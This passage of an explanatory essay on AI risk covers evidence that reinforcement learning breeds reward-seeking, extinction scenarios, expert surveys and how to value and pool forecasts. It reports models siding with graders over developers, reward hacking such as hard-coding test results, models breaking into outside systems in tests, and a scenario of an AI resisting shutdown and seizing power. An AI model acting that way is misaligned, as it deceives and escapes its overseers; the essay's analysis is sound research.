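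Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the model earned reward only for correct answers. The share of correct hints varied across runs from 10% to 90%. They then measured how often the model followed wrong hints on 512 other questions. When at least half the training hints had been right, the model followed almost every wrong hint by the end of training. The sum of the covariances over the run closely predicted the rise in following wrong hints.

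The experiment provides evidence of a pressure, but also of how much the result depends on people's choices. With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a random guess, so following it brings no extra reward. The rule for rewarding answers was the same in every run, but the researchers controlled how much extra reward came from following the hints.

A more worrying trait is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, suggests that training would tend to produce this trait because keeping track of the grader reliably earns high reward under almost any reward function. This resembles instrumental convergence, but the model doesn't need to start with a long-term goal, because training would reinforce the habit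 anyway.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the post that accompanied the paper, describes a test for reward-seeking in four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from successive stages of a training run that had no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Apollo Research concluded that reinforcement learning can produce models that act against their developers' intentions when they believe this will bring more reward.

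That result comes from one training run at one company. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Reward-seeking is therefore not an inevitable result of this kind of training, though we can't tell from Olmo 3 what would happen in larger runs.

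The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when reward-seeking should become dominant. An AI model can do well on a single type of task by learning tricks specific to it, without representing the idea of reward. If it trains on many types of task, reasoning about the grader may help with all of them, and practice on one carries over to the others. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the tasks are varied enough. This result depends on strong assumptions, including that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific tricks do. The essay describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic and recommends experiments.

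Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, expresses such arguments in quantities that researchers can measure. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several training set-ups. Such measurements could show whether varied training favours reward-seeking, as the toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests. If it does, the pressure towards reward-seeking may grow as developers improve their products, because they want varied training to make models more generally capable. A difference in training variety might also explain why o3 showed the effect and Olmo 3 didn't, but so might differences in model size or training length.

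Milder versions of the problem are already common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code or playing down problems. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 ICML paper, describes four training games with hidden loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

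Developers can nonetheless change what selection favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it far from certain that models will end up caring mainly about their scores. It mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting a loophole is acceptable there, so that the model can exploit it without learning to disobey. A model with good motives can then score nearly as well as one that cares only about its score, so selection favours the second model less strongly.

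### Benign convergence

Some people expect convergent pressures to make AI go fine. In one version of this view, customers want products that do what they ask, so companies that sell erratic AI should lose business to those that sell reliable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo has prospered while competitors with worse safety records, such as Cruise, have dropped out. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the same kind of selection among copies of an AI agent. A customer gives the next job to the copy that completed the last one, and a platform cuts off a copy that breaks a rule.

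This works only if the people choosing between systems notice bad behaviour and object to it. Passengers notice a crash, but a customer may be pleased with an AI agent that wins contracts by deceiving someone else, and a platform can't punish a rule violation it doesn't detect. *Alignment by Socialization* describes a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task. The scorer therefore rewards the agent for finishing even when a person would have wanted it to stop. So a market in reliable AI could still produce systems that serve their buyers at everyone else's expense.

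A second version holds that ordinary training already gives AI systems decent values. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended a view of this kind in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), where they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers can inspect and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. They also argued that models should pick up human values early, because the text they learn from is full of them. The term "by default" is slightly misleading here, since developers still have to do the training, but Belrose and Pope expect steering to be easy enough that normal commercial effort will be sufficient.

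*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lends this view some support. It found that the text about AI used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, affects how well aligned a model is afterwards, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it. But text about badly behaved AI can make a model less aligned. For more capable systems, the strongest objection, implied by Hubinger's worry, is that good behaviour from models people can still check is limited evidence about models they can't.

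A third version concerns moral reasoning. If moral truths can be discovered, and discovering them moves a reasoner to act on them, then sufficiently capable AI systems might come to share good values whatever their developers intended. Both premises are controversial. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so an AI might understand human morality perfectly and not care about it. Even if all capable reasoners converged on the same values, people might not like a future shaped by those values.

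### Five routes to extinction

People who expect the worst also expect it to happen in very different ways. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories: killing that nobody intended, and killing intended by a state, another institution, individuals or AI itself. Every such event fits at least one category, and they assign any that fits several to the first in this order. They wrote a scenario for each category.

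| Who intends to kill | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over work and politics, farmland gives way to solar panels, and people starve |
| States | Armies of drones follow automatic rules for retaliation, and a border violation escalates into world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a lethal pathogen |
| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in realistic simulations |
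| AI | An AI that runs a social media service fears being shut down, acquires more general abilities and helps to seize power |

Critch and Tsimerman offer the scenarios as illustrations and give no probabilities for them. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates and futures in which people survive but lose control. Two people with the same p(doom) could still worry about different routes, and Critch and Tsimerman note that each route calls for different preventive measures.

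Intent differs from steering, and most of the scenarios combine deliberate choices with convergent pressures. In the first, economic competition drives people out, but only after legislators choose to give robots legal rights. In the second, leaders tighten the automatic rules to look tough and later find that reversing them would look weak. Instrumental convergence is clearest in the fifth, where the social media AI seeks more skills because many things could threaten its survival.

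### How experts divide

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence that experts have different views of what causes AI outcomes. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, before and after reading a short passage about AI.

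Respondents were split on how AI will behave. About 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35% that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly. But 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge on their own in sufficiently advanced AIs. People who agreed with one of the first two statements tended to agree with the other, and to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People who hold the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view tend to expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

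The two camps are loose groupings. Field linked two statements whenever the correlation between them was statistically significant and at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents also shared views with both camps. Of the whole sample, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

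Field attributes much of the scepticism to unfamiliarity. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Scalable oversight means keeping control of AI systems more capable than the people checking them. Among respondents who knew about it, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The passages changed opinions very little, although they may have been too short to make up for respondents' unfamiliarity.

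Only about 10% of the people invited responded, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. None of the nine statements required respondents to give a probability, so the survey can't show whether people with the same p(doom) belong to different camps. It does show that experts disagree about what AI is like, and that their views on this correlate with how worried they are and how soon they want more powerful AI.

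### When steering and competition affect each other

Someone might object that human steering and convergent pressures are too entangled to separate. Governments consider their rivals when they regulate AI, and companies pay for safety research partly because customers want it. As a simple example, suppose two AI companies each decide whether to be careful or to rush. If both are careful, each gains 3. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the careful one gains 1. If both rush, each gains 2. Each company gains 1 more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end up worse off than if both had been careful.

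Now suppose that a government fines any company that rushes 1.5. If the other company is careful, rushing now brings 2.5 and being careful brings 3. If the other company rushes, rushing brings 0.5 and being careful brings 1. Both companies will be careful, and competition will now help keep them careful. But the companies may lobby against the fine, and the government may worry about falling behind another country. If these pressures lead it to cut the fine to 0.5, rushing will again bring more than being careful.

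Steering can also create new pressures by accident. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of killing by AI, the public won't allow highly general AI systems to affect anyone without consent. Companies respond by housing such systems in special facilities, where the systems direct human employees. These companies outperform the ones that people run, and people entrust more and more decisions to them.

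The distinction between human steering and convergent pressures still holds, but it is a matter of degree. Forecasters can ask how much the probability of a fine outcome would change if a particular group made a particular choice by a particular date, instead of asking whether people or pressures will decide the outcome. Someone who thinks pressures are overwhelming will say that it would hardly change. Someone who believes in gradual disempowerment may say that it would change a lot if governments acted by 2030 and very little if they waited until 2050. These two people might give the same overall probability, even though only the second sees a reason to act early.

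### Which observations would favour each picture

People can read the same news as support for opposing views. When AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Sam reported that some people saw careless testing and others saw models slipping out of control. A more informative test would fix the testing environment, tell the models clearly what was off limits, and check whether they still looked for ways out. If the break-ins stopped, that would support the view that better practice is enough. If models from several companies kept trying to break out even though it didn't help with their assigned tasks, the case for instrumental convergence would be stronger.

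Methods that keep working as models improve would be evidence for technical steering. Developers would have less reason to fear selection if researchers could use the Price equation or trait selection decomposition to predict which bad traits a large training run would produce, and then prevent them without making the model less capable. Developers would have more reason to fear it if reward-seeking kept returning in new forms each time they suppressed it.

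Political steering is best tested when safety means giving up an advantage. A company that delays a product its competitors are about to release, or a government that keeps to a treaty while a rival gains ground, gives better evidence that steering works than one that signs a promise requiring no sacrifice. Repeated failures to make such sacrifices would support the argument from competition. So would a growing economy in which people's share of income and their influence over governments both shrank, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

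If benign convergence occurs because markets reward good behaviour in general, AI agents that harm third parties should lose customers even when they serve their own users well. If it occurs because good reasoning leads to good values, systems that different developers trained on different data should agree more about ethics as they become more capable, and should act on those values even when doing so reduces their reward. Agreement alone would be weak evidence, because different training sets may still contain many of the same texts.

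## Which futures count as going fine

People who agree about what will decide the outcome may still disagree about whether they would find it acceptable. A description of a future consists of facts about it, such as how many people are alive and who makes the important decisions, while a valuation is a judgement of how good or bad it is. The word "fine" combines the two, because someone's probability that AI goes fine is the total probability of all the futures that person finds acceptable.

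For simplicity, two more imaginary forecasters, D and E, consider only three futures. In the first, AI kills everyone. In the second, people live comfortably, but AI systems permanently make the decisions that matter. In the third, people live comfortably and stay in control.

| Forecaster | Extinction | Comfortable survival under AI control | Survival with humans in control | Futures the forecaster accepts | P(fine) |
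|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Both kinds of survival | 0.6 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Only survival with humans in control | 0.6 |

D and E both put the probability that AI goes fine at 60%, though D thinks extinction is four times as likely as E does. If they learned that humanity would survive, D's estimate would rise to 100% and E's only to about 67%. If they learned instead that humans would not stay in control, D's estimate would fall to 50% and E's to zero.

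Suppose a third forecaster, F, gives the same three probabilities as D but, like E, counts only the future with humans in control as fine. F's chance of a fine outcome is then 20%, compared with D's 60%. An interviewer would probably introduce D as an optimist and F as a pessimist and ask them to debate the evidence, even though they agree about it.

### From a ranking to a yes or no

D and F may rank the three futures in the same order, with human control best and extinction worst. They differ only in which futures they count as fine, and someone who hears "60%" or "20%" can't tell which futures the number includes.

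In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), Nate Soares sorted futures into seven grades. The top grade, "strong utopia", requires at least 95% of the future's potential value. "Pretty good" futures are at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. Two lower grades cover futures that are no better than that but no worse than an empty universe, divided by whether they contain much conscious experience. The bottom two grades are dystopias. This scheme keeps far more information than a yes or no, but one reader who began filling in probabilities gave up, unsure what "value" meant and whose values to use. Another reader advised using one's own values, but then two people who both give "pretty good" a 30% chance may still have different futures in mind.

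The alternative is to give probabilities for specific events and let readers decide which outcomes count as fine. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, did this in 2023 after seeing people misinterpret figures he had given on a podcast. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 percentage points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in those ten years at 46%. That figure combined the 22% chance of takeover, the 9 points for deaths from other causes, and 15 points for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

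Someone who adopted all of Christiano's estimates could report an 80% chance of avoiding disaster if they counted only mass death, 78% if they counted only takeover, or 54% if they counted every irreversible failure. All three could be described as "more likely than not". Christiano warned that the figures were very rough and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another, so the gap between 80% and 78% means little. The 54% figure is much lower because it answers a broader question.

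A colleague who replied to Christiano gave doom 31% and a fine outcome 36%, and left the remaining 33% for futures that fit none of the usual categories. The same person thought many humans would live pretty reasonable lives after about half the takeovers. D would accept those futures, but E would not.

### Comfort without control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts people as disempowered only if their loss of influence is permanent. People who let AI run their hospitals and courts but could take back control would not meet that definition. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class permanent disempowerment as an existential risk, along with extinction, because both would permanently prevent humanity from reaching its potential.

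The best argument for E's side is an old one about slavery. Hardly anyone now accepts the claim, recalled in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), that a happy slave had no need to be freed. A person whose freedom depends on a master's good mood is not free, even if the mood never changes. On this view, the same would be true of a whole species whose freedom AI systems could take away.

D could reply that the comparison assumes too much. Slave owners took people's labour and decided whom they could marry. *When Autonomy Breaks* describes autonomy as the capacity to run one's own life, including deciding what to believe and whom to love. An AI that governed the world might leave people that capacity. Most people alive today have almost no influence over the direction of civilisation, and they don't regard their lives as a catastrophe.

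*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reviews work that helps locate the disagreement. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: AI systems may exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get desirable things (incapacitation), or play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Someone who accepts comfortable survival under AI control is probably picturing only disenfranchisement. Nyholm questions the assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad. The framework in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* allows that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

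E still has a good answer to the point about ordinary people's lack of influence. One voter can't do much, but voters together can remove a bad government, while a disempowered humanity could never correct anything. In this argument control matters as insurance, so the argument depends on a prediction that things might go wrong under AI rule. D and E could suppose that the AI systems will certainly stay kind forever, to find out how much of their disagreement is about values. If E would then accept the future, they disagree about how AI will behave. If E would still call it a catastrophe, E values human control for its own sake, and forecasts of how AI will behave can't resolve their disagreement.

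### Successors without humans

D, E and F all count human extinction as bad, but some people think it isn't necessarily bad. An asteroid strike might leave nobody behind, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity would probably build their own civilisation. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* considers whether that civilisation would be worse than a human one. It finds no clear answer under total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, no matter whose it is.

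The argument depends largely on whether AI systems would be conscious. Octopuses and humans are widely thought to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm, which suggests that consciousness arose more than once and may not be rare. Most theories explain consciousness by ways of processing information that machines could share. Strange goals wouldn't rule out a good future. According to the essay, there is no great moral difference between a person's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for a paperclip, if satisfying each brings a conscious being satisfaction. AI systems that learned from human writing would also probably pick up many human ideas about what matters.

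Christiano had already objected to the intuition behind such arguments. He thought people were comparing AI to the children we raise, when they could just as accurately compare it to the corporations we create. His example was an "automated PepsiCo" that spreads through the universe doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit.

Soares's objection is more revealing because he shares most of the essay's values. He hopes to see minds in silicon with new kinds of desires and joys, and thinks people should treat them with the same respect as biological people. Yet he expects AI built with anything like current methods to turn the reachable universe into a "valueless wasteland", and he gave about a 90% chance that a future under misaligned superintelligence would largely lack conscious experience. His dispute with the essay is therefore mostly about which AI successors we would get, rather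 than whether AI successors could be good.

Critics in the essay's discussion also proposed keeping humans in charge for now, since humans could hand over to AI later if that proved best. The essay's author replied that this assumes something special about human values. The author added that humans might never make the choice the critics hope for, and that people who die of old age are replaced by others anyway. One critic disagreed about what humans would do with the universe, and expected more of its value to come from people who deliberately try to create value.

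Extinction is more clearly bad under two other moral views in the essay. People who want the human species to continue for its own sake would see its replacement as a loss, however happy the replacements were. People who care mainly about those alive now would object because everyone would die. The author finds the second reason stronger, but adds that without radical life extension, which AI might provide, everyone alive now will die of old age. A reader could accept this and still think it worse for everyone to die at once, with no children or friends left to continue what they had begun.

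### Survival that wastes most of what was possible

E's favourite future, with people comfortable and in control, might still disappoint someone with higher standards. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes "surviving", the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, from "flourishing", how good the future will be if we do. He measures flourishing as a share of the value of the best feasible future. To illustrate, he supposes an 80% chance of surviving and 10% flourishing, figures close to his own views.

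On those numbers, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), 36 times as much. A person with these beliefs who takes "fine" to mean that we survive could truthfully report an 80% chance that AI goes fine, while expecting humanity to miss out on 92% of the value of the best feasible future.

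MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his coauthor on part of the series, point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Our descendants might make errors just as large without noticing. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who may do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Even this could fall far short on some moral views, for example because it is too small or bans the most valuable experiences as unnatural.

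They also give a simple model of why one error might matter so much. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Much of the conclusion comes from the choice to multiply. If more happiness can make up for less diversity, multiplying exaggerates the harm done by a single weak factor. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because the product can't be negative.

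MacAskill and Moorhouse define such percentages by gambles. A future is worth 60% if it is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. If they are right that most wonderful-looking futures score low, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to the certainty of many of those futures. They admit that this isn't intuitive, and add that it could be wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf even if its expected value is higher.

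Many people will take that consequence as a reason to reject the scale. They think a common-sense utopia is fine and that taking a 40% risk of killing everyone to get something better would be monstrous. One reader of *p utopia is more important than p doom* called a superintelligence aligned to normal human values "a big win", and the author answered that such an outcome hardly contributes to expected value compared with utopia. Moorhouse himself has warned of a "missing mood" in this way of talking. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, he points out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one sounds barren, but our own world with all its pain removed might score no higher.

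Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* follows the philosopher Karl Popper in objecting that nobody can rank possible futures without making big assumptions about what people will discover and come to value. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and he would rather aim for a society able to work it out than for any particular utopia. But he would still call a comfortable future a failure if it closed off the chance to find something better.

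### Health and wealth without happiness

Forecasters can disagree about what is good even when they consider only the next few decades. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public on the LEAP panel in spring 2026 expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. These are shares of people, so an expert who thought a good outcome only slightly more likely than a bad one may have counted the same as one who was certain.

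To give an overall verdict, panellists had to weigh gains against losses. About 73% of the experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, and 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered the questions about relationships and overall impact, at least 25.9% expected both worse relationships and a positive overall impact (57.5% + 68.4% − 100%). Someone who shared their forecasts but cared more about relationships could reasonably have chosen "negative".

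The same survey asked about the size of AI's effects on society using the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Experts gave an average probability of 11% that AI would reach level 10, on a par with the rise of humans, by 2040. An AI that cured every disease could reach that level, and so could one that killed everybody. The scale involves hardly any judgment of whether the effects are good or bad, while the question about overall impact asks almost entirely for that judgment.

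A later round, in June and July 2026, asked about particular benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* compares experts' median forecasts under different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Experts expect 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. They expect American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. They also expect rapid progress to raise growth in advanced economies from about 2% a year to 5% in 2050.

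Life satisfaction hardly changes in these forecasts. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025. Most of the panel's median forecasts put the figure at about 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040, whatever the speed of AI progress, and none exceeds 6.1. Panellists noted that the average had stayed much the same through the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Some also feared that the new wealth would not be widely shared, or that AI would cause a "crisis in human purpose".

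Suppose two readers accept all of these forecasts. One thinks life satisfaction is what matters, and concludes that all this progress will achieve very little. The other points out that someone who rates life at 5.5 for 95 years gets ten more years of it than someone who gives the same rating for 85, and that over a million more people a year will survive diseases that would have killed them. The second reader may also distrust the ratings. MacAskill and Moorhouse say, of goals in general, that people who get what they wanted tend to raise their expectations. If so, ratings could stay flat even as lives improve.

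Grey and Segerie call the loss of purpose "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for what makes life worth living. In this scenario, people are safe and comfortable but adrift, because AI is better than they are at everything that used to give their lives meaning. This could happen with humans firmly in control, in a future that E would readily accept. The usual reply is that people enjoy many things that others do better, and that they would find new purposes, perhaps together with AI. Grey and Segerie wonder whether people would be satisfied by purposes they had to preserve artificially.

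### Whose interests count

Averages also leave out who gets the benefits. In the LEAP forecasts, rapid progress more than doubles growth in advanced economies, while growth in emerging and developing ones is near 6%, their average in the 2000s, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some panellists argued that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries and take away jobs that have traditionally helped poorer countries develop. A person who cares about equality might think worse of the rapid scenario than its averages suggest. The poor also gain in that scenario, because it saves lives from diseases that persist largely because of poverty and weak health systems. An egalitarian can welcome that and still object to a future where, in one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, some people live short, natural lives beside others with extraordinarily long, enhanced ones.

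If AI systems have interests, those could matter far more. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect digital beings to greatly outnumber biological ones if societies create them in large numbers. If owners can treat digital beings however they like, as they can other software, most of the beings in E's preferred future might be much worse off than they could have been. But if digital beings had full rights, humans could lose control, because a fast-growing digital population with votes would soon form the majority.

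*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a similar conflict in AI design. The conditions in which an AI might flourish seem to clash with the usual ways of making it safe, which keep its goals, resources and sense of self-worth under human control. Developers might avoid the conflict by building systems that enjoy serving people, but some philosophers would still object to owning a being with moral status, however willing it was. Others see no evidence that AI systems feel anything, and on their view giving up safety for the systems' sake would protect nobody. Two people who agree about what humans will experience can therefore disagree about whether the future is a success or a moral disaster.

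### Thresholds and expected value

A forecaster can assign each future a value instead of drawing a line, then multiply each value by that future's probability and add up the results to get an expected value. Suppose D and E both assign 0 to extinction, 1 to survival with humans in control, and 0.5 to comfortable survival under AI control. D's expected value is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.4, and E's is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.75, even though both said 60% when asked for a single probability.

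A threshold also hides improvements that don't cross it. If someone found a way to raise the value of life under AI control from 0.5 to 0.9, D's expected value would rise to 0.56, but D would still say 60%. A tiny improvement that moved a likely future just over the threshold, however, could change the answer a lot. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it achieves more than 50% of the best feasible value and a "eutopia" if it achieves more than 90%, but they say there is "nothing magical" about the 50% line. On their scale, going from 10% to 20% is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%.

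The threshold would discard little information if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to perfect. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that many people who expect superintelligence see outcomes as effectively all-or-nothing, depending on whether we solve alignment. For them, the probability of a fine outcome nearly equals the expected value of the future.

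Expected values depend heavily on how much value each further improvement adds. The economist Chad Jones modelled the trade-off between the wealth AI might bring and the risk of extinction, and *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* summarises the results. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, a common assumption, large gains could justify even a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption falls off faster, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling, even unlimited wealth justifies only small risks. Larger risks could be justified in that case if AI also makes people live much longer, because added years of life don't lose value in the same way.

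Combining several people's valuations is a harder problem. Gambles can show how much better one person considers one future than another, but they don't give a common unit for comparing valuations between people. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with three moral views that one person might be undecided between, and the arithmetic is the same if three people each hold one of those views.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
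|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value has no limit in either direction | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Value has an upper and a lower limit | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Value has only an upper limit | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Averaging the columns gives common-sense utopia a value of about 0.53, so the group should prefer it to a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. But the table assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between the best feasible future and extinction. We could just as well assume that everyone has the same amount at stake between extinction and the worst feasible future. To do that, we divide the third person's numbers by 10,000, which doesn't change that person's preferences. The averages are then about 0.27 for common-sense utopia and 0.67 for the best future. Common-sense utopia is now worth only 40% as much as the best future, so the group should prefer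 the gamble.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find both of these scales implausible, because the weight each gives to some views would change if astronomers discovered that the universe was larger than we thought. They prefer to adjust the scales so that values vary equally widely on every view, but the three people might disagree about that choice too. Numbers can't represent some moral views at all, because on those views certain futures are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good.

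Forecasters don't need a common scale if they publish a probability for each future they describe, as Christiano did for several events. Readers can then add up the probabilities of the futures they find acceptable. Using D's three probabilities, D would get 60% and F would get 20%. The descriptions must be detailed enough to separate futures that readers would judge differently. "Survival with humans in control" could include both a world in which people own billions of suffering digital minds and a world without any, and readers who would accept only the second need a separate probability for it.

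## What is lost when estimates are combined

When several people publish probabilities, readers usually want a single number for the group, so someone pools the answers. That person has to choose a pooling rule and decide whether to pool people's final probabilities or their estimates for the separate steps behind them. Pooling the step estimates can produce a number that everyone in the group would reject.

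### Three pooling rules

If one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is 25.5%.

The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). The first forecaster's odds are 1/99 and the second's are 1. We multiply the odds, take the square root (or the nth root, for n forecasters) and turn the result back into a probability:

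√(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.1005, and 0.1005 / 1.1005 ≈ 9.1%

The calculation uses odds because probabilities would give inconsistent results. If two estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 1% and 50%, their geometric mean is about 7%. The corresponding chances of no catastrophe are 99% and 50%, and their geometric mean is about 70%. The two results add up to only 77% instead of 100%.

The median is the middle answer or, when there are only two answers, the point halfway between them, which is 25.5% again. If a third forecaster says 5%, the median is 5%, the arithmetic mean is 18.7% and the geometric mean of odds is 7.5%.

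Each rule suits a different belief about the forecasters. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of them has the right picture of the world and we have no idea which. We should then give 1% and 50% equal weight, by the law of total probability.

The geometric mean of odds treats each person's odds as a measure of how much evidence they have. On its scale, the step from 1% down to 0.01% is about as big as the step from 50% down to 1%. That works well for people who have thought hard about very small probabilities, but badly if somebody writes 0.01% just to mean "hardly any chance". A single answer of zero would make the pooled figure zero even if everyone else said 50%.

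The median is suitable when some extreme answers may be mistakes or protests. If the highest of the three forecasters said 99% instead of 50%, the median would still be 5%. But that forecaster might have noticed something the others had missed.

The two means also behave differently when forecasters update on news. Suppose both original forecasters learn something they judge four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. By Bayes' rule, the first goes from 1% to 3.9% and the second from 50% to 80%. The geometric mean of odds then gives 28.7%, whether we update before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean gives 42% if we update first and 58% if we pool first. The second forecaster thought the news more likely to begin with, and so deserves more weight once it arrives, but averaging the updated forecasts equally leaves out this extra weight.

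### Pooling the steps of an argument

Suppose a catastrophe requires AI systems to escape human control and then do great harm. One person gives the first step a probability of 0.9 and the second, assuming the first has happened, 0.1. Another person reverses these numbers. Each multiplies the two probabilities and gets a 9% chance of catastrophe.

Averaging their answers for each step gives 0.5 for both, so the probability of the catastrophe becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, nearly three times the figure both people agree on. The median and the geometric mean of odds also give 0.5 for each step, so they lead to the same 25%.

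Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied a similar problem in courts where several judges vote on a case that depends on more than one question. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract, the defendant broke it, and the breach caused a loss. Three judges each reject a different claim and accept the other two. All three conclude that the defendant isn't liable, yet each claim has a two-to-one majority. A court that voted claim by claim would therefore hold the defendant liable against the opinion of every judge.

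Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that any voting procedure will sometimes produce incomplete or contradictory collective opinions if it meets three modest conditions: it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, treats everyone alike, and applies the same rule to every claim. A group can still reach consistent conclusions, but it has to give something up, for example by voting only on the final question.

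For probabilities, the corresponding solution is to let each person multiply first and then average the results, which gives 9%. This is linear pooling, a weighted arithmetic mean, applied to each person's whole set of beliefs. As an odd side effect, it can make steps strongly linked when nobody believes they are. Suppose each of the two people thinks the steps are independent, so that learning about one would tell them nothing about the other. The pooled beliefs give each step a 50% chance but both together only 9%, so the chance of the second step given the first is 9/50, or 18%, rather than 50%.

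The steps are linked because we are unsure whom to trust. If AI systems escape control, we have more reason to trust the person who expected it, who also thinks that great harm is unlikely to follow. Averaging the estimates for each step separately and then multiplying the averages loses this information.

### Carlsmith's six steps

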